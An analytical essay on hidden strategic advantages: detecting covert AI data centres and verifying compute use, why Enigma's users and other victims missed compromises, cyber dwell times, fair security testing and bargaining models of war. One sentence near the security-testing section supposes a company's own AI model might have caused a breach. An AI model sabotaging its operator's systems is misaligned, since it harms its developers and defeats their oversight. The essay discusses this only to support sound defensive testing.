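Satellite images are good evidence of how far construction has progressed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show construction yards at the site five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. If the structures in later images are the ones Khazna meant, they were only nearing completion in August.

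Estimating how much computing a finished site contains is harder. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans outside a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and works out the site's power from that. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that, according to Epoch, the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half its model's estimate, because nobody can see how fast the fans are turning. The true power of a site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 200.

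Epoch's cooling method put the power of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, at 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published figure of 300 but is not very precise. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, it corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 H100s.

The Federation's report gets a better result from the substations, which bring in power from the grid. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation as 150 megawatts, and images showed a second of about the same size. The report inferred that the second would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although local officials had offered xAI permits for 15.

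These successes depended on knowing where to look. Epoch supplemented images with permits and company documents, which a secret program would not publish. As of November 2025, the sites in Epoch's database held only about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. According to the Federation's report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding a data centre from scratch, since large ones can look like warehouses and smaller ones can sit inside existing buildings.

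Automated searches might help with this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite software that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and nobody had tried to hide those sites. Intelligence agencies also have better satellites than the public and can compare the images with intercepted messages.

### People, papers and products

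A developer's staff and products could reveal more about its research, but most of these signs have many innocent explanations. A rival can watch whom a developer hires and which well-known researchers stop appearing at conferences. A company that suddenly recruits dozens of chip designers is probably planning a chip, but recruiting more AI researchers reveals little because all its competitors are doing the same. Hiring will also become less informative as AI does more of the research, because a secret program will need fewer people.

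Flyorov's method works badly on AI developers today because nearly all of them have become more secretive. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. Companies now keep much of this to themselves for commercial reasons. If 95 percent of developers with a hidden program published little about their methods, but so did 90 percent of those without one, a developer's silence would raise the probability that it had a hidden program from 5 percent to only 5.3 percent. It would be much stronger evidence if people who had regularly published on one subject suddenly stopped.

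An unexplained delay in releasing a model is also ambiguous. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, so outsiders who judged the company by its newest product would have underestimated it. OpenAI used much of the delay for safety testing, but a rival could equally have suspected a failed training run, a shortage of chips or secret use of the model.

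Sudden results are more convincing because they are hard to fake. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how DeepSeek's R1 made people reassess the whole competition in AI. But a result shows what a developer could do some time ago, and a developer who wants to hide a lead will avoid making one public.

Some people drew a broader conclusion from DeepSeek. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of a US congressional commission on China, said he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume this at all times (The Washington Times, 2025). That may be a sensible precaution, but someone who always assumes it can't treat it as a conclusion from evidence. American analysts made a similar assumption about Iraq in 2002.

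### What a building leaves hidden

Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would show only how much computing power it has. The same data centre could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run an unreleased model on military research. Epoch warns that it may not know who uses a data centre, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from others, sometimes under secret arrangements.

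The building also doesn't show how good the rival's methods are. At the rate of improvement the RAND team cited, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can do almost three times as much with the same chips. An analyst comparing satellite images of the two sides' data centres would think they were equal. Similarly, a German photograph of the huts at Bletchley Park would not have shown that the people inside were reading Enigma.

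A covert lead may therefore not need a secret building. A developer could keep its best model for internal use in a publicly known data centre, alongside the models it sells, and a search for hidden sites would miss it.

### Checking what a data centre runs

Governments could try to learn more by agreeing to inspect each other's data centres, as they do with nuclear plants. Under nuclear treaties, countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors measure it. Some agreements also open certain non-nuclear sites to inspection (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the designs of data centres for hidden rooms and using cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips.

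Inspectors would also need to find out what the chips were doing, without seeing the owner's commercial secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this by monitoring every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world:

1. A device on the cables computes hashes, the short codes that Anthropic used to prove it had found software flaws, from all the data going in and out.
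2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The owner sends it to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches.
4. Computers at the facility rerun the work to check that it was what the owner had declared.

The owner can watch what the device sends to the inspectors, because a simple piece of glass splits the light in the cable and gives each side a copy. Neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system, in which the computers that examine the evidence are not connected to any network.

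The inspectors would need to rerun only a sample of the jobs. If they checked a random 1 percent and could always recognise a false declaration, an owner who ran 300 forbidden jobs would have a 95 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). With only 10 forbidden jobs, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. AI work is also difficult to rerun exactly, and the owner could hide something in small unexplained differences between the original and the rerun.

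The device is meant to make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building, though it doesn't directly stop anyone from running one. It should work well for a new model's weights but much less well for a new training method, which might fit on a single page.

None of these systems is ready. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found in 2026 that even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology. It also considered devices that measure a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work the centre is doing. Another option it considered was AI inspectors that would examine a rival's secrets, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then have their memories erased.

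All of this requires the rival's consent, which the owner of a covert lead would have good reason to refuse. Refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden program, since an innocent developer might also refuse to protect its trade secrets. The Institute for Progress therefore recommends that American intelligence agencies find ways to monitor foreign computing without cooperation. The system that Cankaya and colleagues propose also can't monitor undeclared data centres, because inspectors must know where a building is before they can put a device on its cables.

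### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most data centres of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The lower figure rests on a single public analysis, and they acknowledge that concealment needs much more study. On this evidence, a determined state could probably hide a site of 10,000 H100s, but detection probably becomes more likely than not somewhere in the tens of thousands.

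The sea is an unlikely place to hide a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studied whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s in sealed containers on the seabed. It found that power and cooling were manageable and that satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs were the main difficulty. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and technicians couldn't reach them.

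Building an underwater site would also attract attention. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track them. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as another kind of industrial plant. They also note that deterrence in AI depends on being able to find a rival's computers, since a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a site it can't locate.

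A state could instead divide the chips among several smaller sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes Google DeepMind work that cut the data distant sites must exchange during training by a factor of 100. But Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of the size of a leading one. A finished model is much easier to run across several sites, because each site can work on different problems.

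Dividing the chips among several sites doesn't necessarily make them easier to hide, because a rival has to find only one site to become suspicious. Suppose a single large site has an 80 percent chance of being discovered. If discoveries are independent, ten small sites are safer only if each has less than about a 15 percent chance. At 20 percent each, the chance that a rival finds at least one is about 89 percent.

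A hidden site near the upper end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range would be small beside the largest known ones. Epoch estimates that Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio uses 691 megawatts, more than four times the 150 megawatts that 100,000 H100s might need. With similar chips, the hidden program would need methods about a year and a half ahead to match what Meta could do there. A state could still do a lot of damage with a smaller site, for example by running a stolen model to search for software flaws. But a developer trying to build the world's best model would usually do better to use a large, visible data centre and hide only what it is running.

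## Why victims of a hidden advantage fail to notice

The victim of a hidden advantage sees its own ships sink and its own plans fail, which is better evidence than the distant signs, such as new substations and missing papers, that an analyst looking for a rival's hidden program has to work from. Germany had about five years of such evidence and still trusted Enigma.

German officers repeatedly investigated the security of the Enigma machine, and each time concluded that the enemy could not be reading its messages regularly. They blamed their losses on spies, on their own radio operators, on direction finding (locating a ship from its radio signals) and above all on radar. *Search for Security*, a study of the German navy's surviving reviews, describes flawed methods and a refusal to take fairly obvious signs seriously. The reviewers rarely tried to break their own traffic and, as Ratcliff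 recounts, took great comfort from the number of possible keys.

### The trouble with counting keys

Miller, who calculated how many settings Enigma had, quotes a German cryptographer who admitted that no cipher was unbreakable in theory but still judged Enigma "virtually incapable of solution" if the keys were handled properly. Enigma did have an enormous number of keys, but that matters only to an enemy who has to try them one by one. People solve newspaper cryptograms by hand, even though these puzzles, in which each letter stands for another, have about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, almost 4,000 times as many as the most common Enigma had.

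Bletchley also avoided trying most of the keys. Enigma's plugboard alone had about 150 trillion possible settings. The codebreakers guessed a phrase that was probably in a message, and the bombes looked for rotor positions at which the guess did not lead to a contradiction. This ruled out huge numbers of plugboard settings at once, so the machines only had to step through the rotors. There were 60 ways to choose and arrange three rotors from five, each with 17,576 starting positions, or about 1.05 million cases. German habits supplied many of the guesses. Ratcliff notes that commands sometimes sent the same message word for word in several keys, so breaking one key revealed the text of messages in another.

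*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) shows that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers, though they were spread among six organisations that seldom cooperated. When German experts attacked their own side's machines, they often succeeded. In 1937 Erich Hüttenhain, an astronomer who had just joined the high command's cipher bureau, and a colleague found they could solve a message from a new teleprinter cipher machine within two days. In 1939 he found a way to break another machine, which the army considered secure, using only a hundred letters of text.

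Germany examined Enigma itself this way only very late. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's once top-secret study, which the NSA has released, reports that in 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to examine the machine. Within a few months he showed how to find the key from a correct guess of 50 letters of a message. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but the order came too late to matter.

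### Suspecting the wrong weakness

The Germans were more suspicious than they later admitted. After conquering Poland in 1939, they found decrypts of their own messages and learned that a Polish organisation had been reading Enigma. The Poles they questioned did not reveal the method. German cryptographers spotted a weakness in the way operators sent message settings. But they thought an enemy would need a special machine or a long punched-card operation to exploit it, and doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. They corrected the procedure, added plugboard cables and dropped the matter.

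More warnings came later. An Allied prisoner in North Africa described a large British and American "park" of punched-card machines, which Meyer thinks was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed it up. In August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat meeting point over nine days. That same month an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The navy considered whether someone had broken Enigma, but preferred to blame radar and treason.

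Meyer argues that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew of a large, mechanised effort to break Enigma. They divided their traffic among more keys, gave each U-boat special settings and kept some important orders off the radio. He is inferring beliefs from actions, and armies tighten their security in wartime for many reasons, so the Germans may have known less than he suggests. But their precautions do show they feared that somebody was stealing or selling the keys. The changes made Bletchley's work harder without stopping it. Some officers who distrusted Enigma moved their most secret messages to teleprinter ciphers, which the British were also reading.

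### British, American and other victims

The British were slow to notice when their own ciphers were broken. In early 1942 the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, broke the cipher that the British, American and Canadian navies shared for convoys. At its best it read perhaps 80 percent of the messages, though often too late to use them. A change to the cipher in December 1942 set the B-Dienst back for about two months, but it then read the messages again until the Allies replaced the cipher in June 1943. Meyer says the Royal Navy changed its ciphers reluctantly even after discovering that the Germans were reading them.

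Ultra provided the best evidence that Germany was reading Allied convoy signals, because German messages to U-boats contained details that could only have come from them. The Germans might have discovered Ultra in the same way, since they were reading British messages too, but the British sent Ultra through separate, much stronger ciphers. Heinz Bonatz, the former B-Dienst head who still trusted Enigma in 1970, argued that his service would have seen signs of a break in the messages it deciphered, but those messages did not carry Ultra.

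The US Navy had good cipher machines, but John Walker sold the keys to the Soviet Union. He began spying in late 1967 and later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The navy failed to notice for about 17 years. His former wife reported him to the FBI, but the agent who interviewed her in November 1984 doubted her story and filed it away. A supervisor picked it up about three months later, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985. Officials in Washington would have been right to suspect treachery, unlike the German officers who suspected it in the case of Enigma.

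The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher equipment to more than 120 countries, and from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. They had many of its machines rigged so that they could read customers' messages. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the ownership in 2020, and the *Post* drew on a classified CIA history. According to that account, Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982. The company sent an expert who blamed an outdated voice scrambler and insisted that the company's main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying.

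Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, then resumed its purchases almost immediately. The Soviet Union and China never bought the company's encryption machines because they distrusted its links to the West, though they had no proof that anyone had rigged the machines.

### How confidence survives bad news

Some of these victims relied on tests that could not have revealed the problem. Counting Enigma's keys would have reassured the Germans whether or not the British were reading their messages, and so would Bonatz's search through British signals. German codebreakers also reasoned circularly about Typex, the British machine that resembled Enigma. According to Meyer, they excused their failure to break it by saying that Enigma was unbreakable.

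A review that approves broken ciphers almost as often as sound ones gives little evidence that a cipher is secure. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that an enemy has broken their cipher, and their reviewers would approve 95 percent of sound ciphers but also 90 percent of broken ones. If the reviewers approve this cipher, the chance that it is broken falls only to about 19 percent. Repeating the review with the same methods adds almost no evidence, although ten favourable reports in a row look impressive.

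A reviewer with better methods may still face two explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Allied radar found many U-boats, so an aircraft appearing overhead was poor evidence of codebreaking. In early 1943 Admiral Dönitz's staff compared the U-boats' movements with Allied estimates of their positions, which the B-Dienst had deciphered. They decided that radar and direction finding could account for all but two or three of the estimates. Those exceptions deserved more attention than all the rest, because the Allies would still have gotten many positions from radar even if they were reading German messages.

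Other failures came from letting people judge their own work. Wilhelm Fenner, who ran the high command's codebreaking section, had helped develop Enigma's plugboard. He thought the Poles might occasionally have read a few messages under lucky conditions, but doubted that they had read whole series. Fenner was not entirely to blame, because he never saw the captured Polish documents; he was on bad terms with the army officer who held them. Argentina made a much simpler mistake when it asked the seller whether the product was safe.

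The cost of replacing a system can delay action even when there are serious doubts about its security. German engineers had an improved Enigma rotor ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure. A factory was finishing an order of 12,000 when the war ended. The officials demanded too much proof before acting. If replacing a cipher costs 10 and leaving a broken one in use would cause losses of 100, replacement is worthwhile once the chance of a break exceeds 10 percent, so even a break that a reviewer considers unlikely can justify replacing the cipher.

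A clever attacker also supplies false explanations. The British rumour about long-range radar, like the Crypto AG expert's visit to Buenos Aires, gave the victim something other than the cipher to blame. Bonatz talked with Allied specialists after the war and believed they had confirmed that Enigma was secure. A false explanation supplied this way is harder to correct than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker can see which theory the victim favours and provide more evidence for it. Victims need evidence that the attacker can't easily influence, such as an experiment of their own.

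### How intruders use trust

*Age of Deception* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that deception works through the victim's own institutions. It treats most hacking as "secret statecraft", meaning organised deception for strategic advantage, and argues that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on a disciplined secret organisation and vulnerable institutions for it to exploit. The German armed forces could coordinate fast-moving attacks because thousands of operators trusted the same machine and followed the same routines, and Bletchley exploited that trust and those routines. A government that trusted no clerk, supplier or network would be very hard to deceive but unable to fight a war.

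Recent intrusions into computer networks fit this account well.

| Intrusion | What investigators know about its duration | What the intruders exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Infected updates from March 2020, discovered in December 2020 | Software updates with a valid signature |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years in some networks, by February 2024 | Ordinary accounts and administrative tools |
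| Salt Typhoon | Active since at least 2019, public in autumn 2024 | Telephone networks, including systems for court-ordered wiretaps |
| Dell RecoverPoint | Since at least mid-2024, disclosed in February 2026 | A product for backing up and restoring computers |

Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then spied on a much smaller group that included nine US federal agencies. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from a trial copy of the software in May 2020. Outside experts it brought in did not find the cause, and the department then bought the software. Like the Germans in 1939, the department had found real evidence of a break and dropped the matter because nobody could explain how it worked.

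The US government attributes Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon to China. Volt Typhoon got into American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict. Its operators mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, so their activity looked like routine maintenance. Salt Typhoon spied on calls and messages through telephone companies. Some of its targets were wiretap systems that American law had required the companies to build for the police. Researchers also linked the group behind the Dell intrusions to China.

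In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026) finds Lindsay convincing on sophisticated operations by states but objects to extending the theory to all of cybersecurity. Criminals often succeed by attacking thousands of organisations with the same unpatched flaw, which takes little deception. Lindsay expects the old patterns of deception to continue with AI, because technology did not create them. Healey answers that AI is already transforming the search for software flaws, and that attackers may benefit before defenders do. Both could be right, since an intruder may get in through a flaw that AI found and then stay for years by looking like an ordinary administrator.

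### What dwell times leave out

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median in investigations by Mandiant, Google's security company, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, often on devices that ordinary security software can't monitor. Many organisations keep network logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they had no record of how the intruders got in.

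Healey cites an average of 416 days to discover a breach in 2011. Defenders have certainly improved since then, but the mix of attacks has also changed. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and then reveal themselves to demand payment, which shortens the median discovery time even if defenders are no better at finding spies. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 52 percent of victims first detected the intrusion themselves, and the rest learned of it from someone else.

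All these figures count only intrusions that somebody found. Suppose 100 intruders enter networks, and defenders find 50 of them after 10 days but miss the other 50. The reported median is 10 days, however long the others stay. If better tools then reveal the other 50 after 400 days, the median for all 100 cases jumps to 205 days, even though the defenders have improved. A similar effect may explain part of the latest rise, which Mandiant links to a group of intruders who went undetected for longer.

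Many victims also keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Age of Deception* points out. Average dwell times may therefore leave out the worst cases, because victims either never detected them or never disclosed them. If German officials had calculated an average in 1944 from the codebreaking they had confirmed, they would have left out Ultra.

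### What a fair test would look like

A security test is fair only if the testers can find a weakness when there is one. An organisation can check this by planting flaws without telling the testers. If they find only 3 of 10, a clean report on the rest of the system is weak evidence that it is secure. The planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to judge in advance.

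Two teams searching separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it finds about half of all flaws, its 15 suggest a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain. If 14 had been on both lists, the estimated total would be about 21, the number they had already found. That could mean the search was nearly complete, or that both teams tended to miss the same flaws. Two copies of the same AI model would be especially likely to miss the same flaws, so it is better to use different models and some people.

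Bait can help a victim choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The German navy could have used Enigma to order a meeting at an empty patch of ocean and sent no U-boats there. If Allied aircraft had arrived, neither radar nor direction finding could have explained it. To test for treachery as well, the navy could have used a fresh key that only a few trusted officers had seen. If no aircraft had come, that would have proved little, because the British might have suspected a trap or had none to spare. But if aircraft had come to several such places, that would have been very hard to explain away. A company can run the same kind of test by leaving a convincing but false research file on its network and watching for anyone who opens it or uses what it describes.

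AI makes it much cheaper for a company to attack its own system. A model can search all of the company's code again after every change, and it has no career to protect. But if the model finds nothing, a rival with a better one might still break in. The company can allow for this by giving its model help that a real attacker might not have, such as the source code, an employee's password or far more computing power. If the model breaks in with modest help, the company should assume that a stronger attacker could break in without any. If the company suspects that its own model caused the problem, it should use a different one to investigate.

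Somebody also has to act on the results. Frowein's attack on Enigma was a good test, but it came after four years of war and Germany had no replacement ready. A security team needs the authority to shut down or replace a system before it has final proof, and it should report to someone other than the people who built the system. Too much suspicion can also do harm. In the 1960s and early 1970s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that a Soviet spy had penetrated the agency. His search damaged the careers of loyal officers and disrupted operations against the Soviet Union, and it never found the spy. Planted flaws and bait are useful partly because they can be fairly cheap and don't require anyone to accuse a colleague.

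### How an AI developer could be as wrong as Germany

Suppose an AI developer notices that a foreign competitor keeps adopting its unpublished training methods within a few months. The competitor may have hired former employees, trained on the developer's public models or made the same discoveries independently. All of these happen, so each is believable, just as radar was a believable explanation in 1943. An intruder reading the developer's internal messages would produce much the same pattern, and could make the innocent explanations more convincing by having the competitor publish a plausible account of its own research.

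The developer might ask the engineers who run its network to investigate. They check 90 days of logs and find nothing, but the intruder got in a year ago with a stolen administrator's account. Rebuilding the network would interrupt training for weeks, and executives don't want to lose that time over a suspicion. They might also point to the company's certified security level, even though that level was designed to stop criminals, not a major intelligence agency.

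A government could make a similar mistake about the strength of a rival's AI. If its own best model fails to break a cipher or find a flaw, its experts might report that nobody can. When operations start to go wrong, officials would probably look for a human spy first. They might find one, as the Americans eventually found Walker, and stop looking.

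## Whether hidden advantages make war more or less likely

A government that fails to notice a rival's hidden advantage may go to war expecting to win. It may also stay at peace with a rival it would have attacked had it known about the advantage. Political scientists have argued for both effects, and which one matters more depends heavily on what each side suspects.

We can learn little from Ultra about whether hidden advantages make war more or less likely, because Britain and Germany were already at war when the British began reading Enigma. Poland's codebreakers provide a slightly better test. They read Enigma messages from early 1933 until December 1938, when the Germans gave operators two more rotors to choose from, which cut the Poles off from most of the traffic. Germany invaded Poland less than nine months later. Reading Enigma did not prevent the war or lead Poland to start one,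 but Poland was so much weaker than Germany that it would probably have behaved the same way without codebreakers.

### Why countries fight when both could gain from a deal

War costs lives and money, so two countries that agreed on its likely result could usually both do better by dividing the prize accordingly instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries sometimes fight anyway. He set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the costs, to see whether sensible governments would still fight.

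Suppose countries A and B are disputing territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and the war costs each side 0.1. If both know that A has a 50 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each of them. A should accept any share above 0.40, and B should be willing to concede any share below 0.60. Every division between those limits is better for both than war. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs, the range of possible deals runs from

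p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>

The range is as wide as the two costs combined. Fearon assumes that the countries can divide what they are arguing about, or make up the difference by trading something else, and that their leaders don't enjoy taking risks.

Now suppose A has secretly built something that raises its chance of winning to 75 percent, while B still believes the chance is 50 percent. War is worth 0.65 to A, so A will accept no less. B will concede no more than 0.60. No division satisfies both, so they fight. On average, A gets 0.65 from the war and B gets 0.15. If B had known the truth, the two could have agreed on 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and each would have been better off by 0.1.

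The hidden edge rules out a deal because it is worth 25 percentage points, more than the 20 points the two sides would together lose by fighting. With an edge of 15 points, A would accept 0.55 and a deal would still be possible. So the more destructive a war would be, the larger a hidden edge has to be to rule out a deal.

Fearon points out that ignorance alone can't explain the war, because A could tell B how strong it is. But a weak country would also claim to be strong, in the hope of getting more. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on what German leaders believed. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

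### When showing the edge would destroy it

A could try to prove its strength to B by showing what it has built. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that leaders have often found credible ways to do this without losing much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor, Bismarck, showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. Showing the treaty did not weaken the alliance, but a break in a cipher loses much of its value if it is revealed to the people who use the cipher.

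Suppose B can cancel A's whole edge as soon as it learns of it. A's chance of winning then falls back to 50 percent, and B will concede at most 0.60. A does better by keeping quiet and attacking, which is worth 0.65. If B can cancel only part of the edge, A may still do better by revealing it. A would need to keep more than a 55 percent chance of winning if it can get B to concede as much as B is willing to, or more than 65 percent if they would split the difference. So Green and Long's condition for revealing a capability, that the rival can't respond well, also affects whether the two sides can avoid a war.

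Japan was in roughly A's position before it attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan's much better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses, and its leaders knew how much their own army had improved. Fearon notes that most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat the attack.

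The case fits Fearon's model well but not perfectly, because many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and better information might not have changed that.

### Looking weak in a crisis

A strong country may pretend to be weak even while it is trying to deter an enemy. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) begins with China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American-led forces from conquering North Korea. It issued warnings but moved its army across the border in secret. Soldiers who had to march by day had orders to stand still whenever an aircraft appeared. American commanders thought China had at most about 70,000 troops in Korea, when it had more than 300,000. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack shattered it.

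If the Chinese had shown their army, they might have deterred the Americans. But American aircraft could then have bombed the army before it fought, and Washington could have sent more troops. China had to choose between a better chance of avoiding the battle and a better chance of winning it.

In Slantchev's model, the rival must decide whether to make extra preparations for war, which are worth the cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose the preparations cost 0.1 and reduce a strong opponent's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.55, and a weak opponent's from 0.50 to 0.45. The rival then gains 0.20 by preparing against a strong opponent and 0.05 against a weak one, so preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of facing a strong one is more than a third.

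If the rival starts out thinking its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong country can make the same modest demand as a weak country half the time. Out of 100 opponents, 50 weak ones and 25 strong ones would make that demand, so the rival would think there was a one-third chance that it came from a strong country. That is just low enough for the rival not to prepare.

This deception does not always make war more likely. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, the rival in this example can accept the modest demand every time, but it has to reject a bold one about 22 percent of the time, because weak countries would make bold demands too if it always gave in. A strong country that hides its strength therefore avoids some risk of war.

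The danger arises when a strong country would rather fight, even against a prepared rival, than accept modest terms. It then makes a modest demand partly hoping that the rival will refuse and fight unprepared. It's unclear whether China was in that position, because some historians think it was eager to fight and Slantchev disagrees. If those historians are right, secrecy helped China win its first battles but wasn't the reason it fought.

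Slantchev also finds that strong countries feign weakness less often when surprise would do more damage, because it then takes less suspicion to make the rival prepare. If surprise raised the strong country's chance of winning to 85 percent instead of 75, the rival would prepare once it saw more than a 20 percent chance of facing a strong opponent. The strong country could then feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

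### Arming in secret

China had something to hide before the crisis began. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states may also create such secrets. In their models, two states start out knowing everything about each other and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its arms, even though this can lead to war. Neither can settle on a predictable level, because a state could save money by secretly arming less if its rival always assumed it was heavily armed, and could gain by secretly arming more if its rival always assumed it was weak.

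Saddam Hussein seems to have left his enemies uncertain about his strength in a similar way. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had kept inspectors out of Iraq partly because he feared Iran would discover how weak the country was. That uncertainty may have helped deter Iran, but it also made American officials more likely to believe that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. A prisoner's account of his own motives may be unreliable, and Saddam did let inspectors return a few months before the American invasion.

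### Hidden access to nuclear command systems

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry about a country secretly breaking into the computers that control an enemy's nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons deter well partly because their owner can display them without making them much less dangerous. Even the Soviet Union, which was secretive about most military matters, paraded its missiles through Moscow and let American satellites photograph its missile bases. Revealing an intrusion into a computer network, by contrast, can make it useless, because the victim can often remove it once it knows what to look for.

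Suppose country B is 95 percent sure that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but country A has secretly reduced the chance to 20 percent. In a crisis, B stands firm because it expects A to back down. A stands firm because it knows that B probably couldn't retaliate, but it can't tell B this without prompting B to repair its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay think this is more dangerous than the more familiar scenario, in which a country discovers an intrusion and launches its missiles before it loses control of them. A country that discovers it is weaker than it thought might decide to compromise instead.

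A sensible attacker would still have good reason to hesitate. If losing a city is 100 times as bad as winning the dispute is good, A should be about 99 percent sure of blocking retaliation before it attacks. Hackers can rarely be that sure about a system they have never tried to disable. Players in wargames seem to have been less careful. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study of such games, found that the greater danger was overconfidence in cyber exploits, which encouraged players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players who knew their own systems were vulnerable were also more inclined to let junior commanders or machines launch nuclear weapons, which could make an accident more likely.

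Gartzke and Lindsay's historical example is CANOPY WING, the alleged American programme against Soviet command systems. According to the East German account, the programme's planners considered using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. If the account is accurate, the United States took the idea seriously. But it is not known to have decided the outcome of any crisis.

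### A rival with no reason to attack

These arguments all concern countries that misjudge their present strength. Two countries may also fight because they agree that one will soon be much stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because the rising country can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Suppose A and B are equal today, but both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 75 percent. A war now is worth 0.40 to B, but after the change A could push B down to a share of 0.15. A could try to compensate B by giving it all the territory until the change. B would still do better to attack now unless that period accounted for at least 29 percent of the territory's total future value. B would be fighting to avoid the bad deal it would later have to accept in peace, even if it didn't expect A to attack later.

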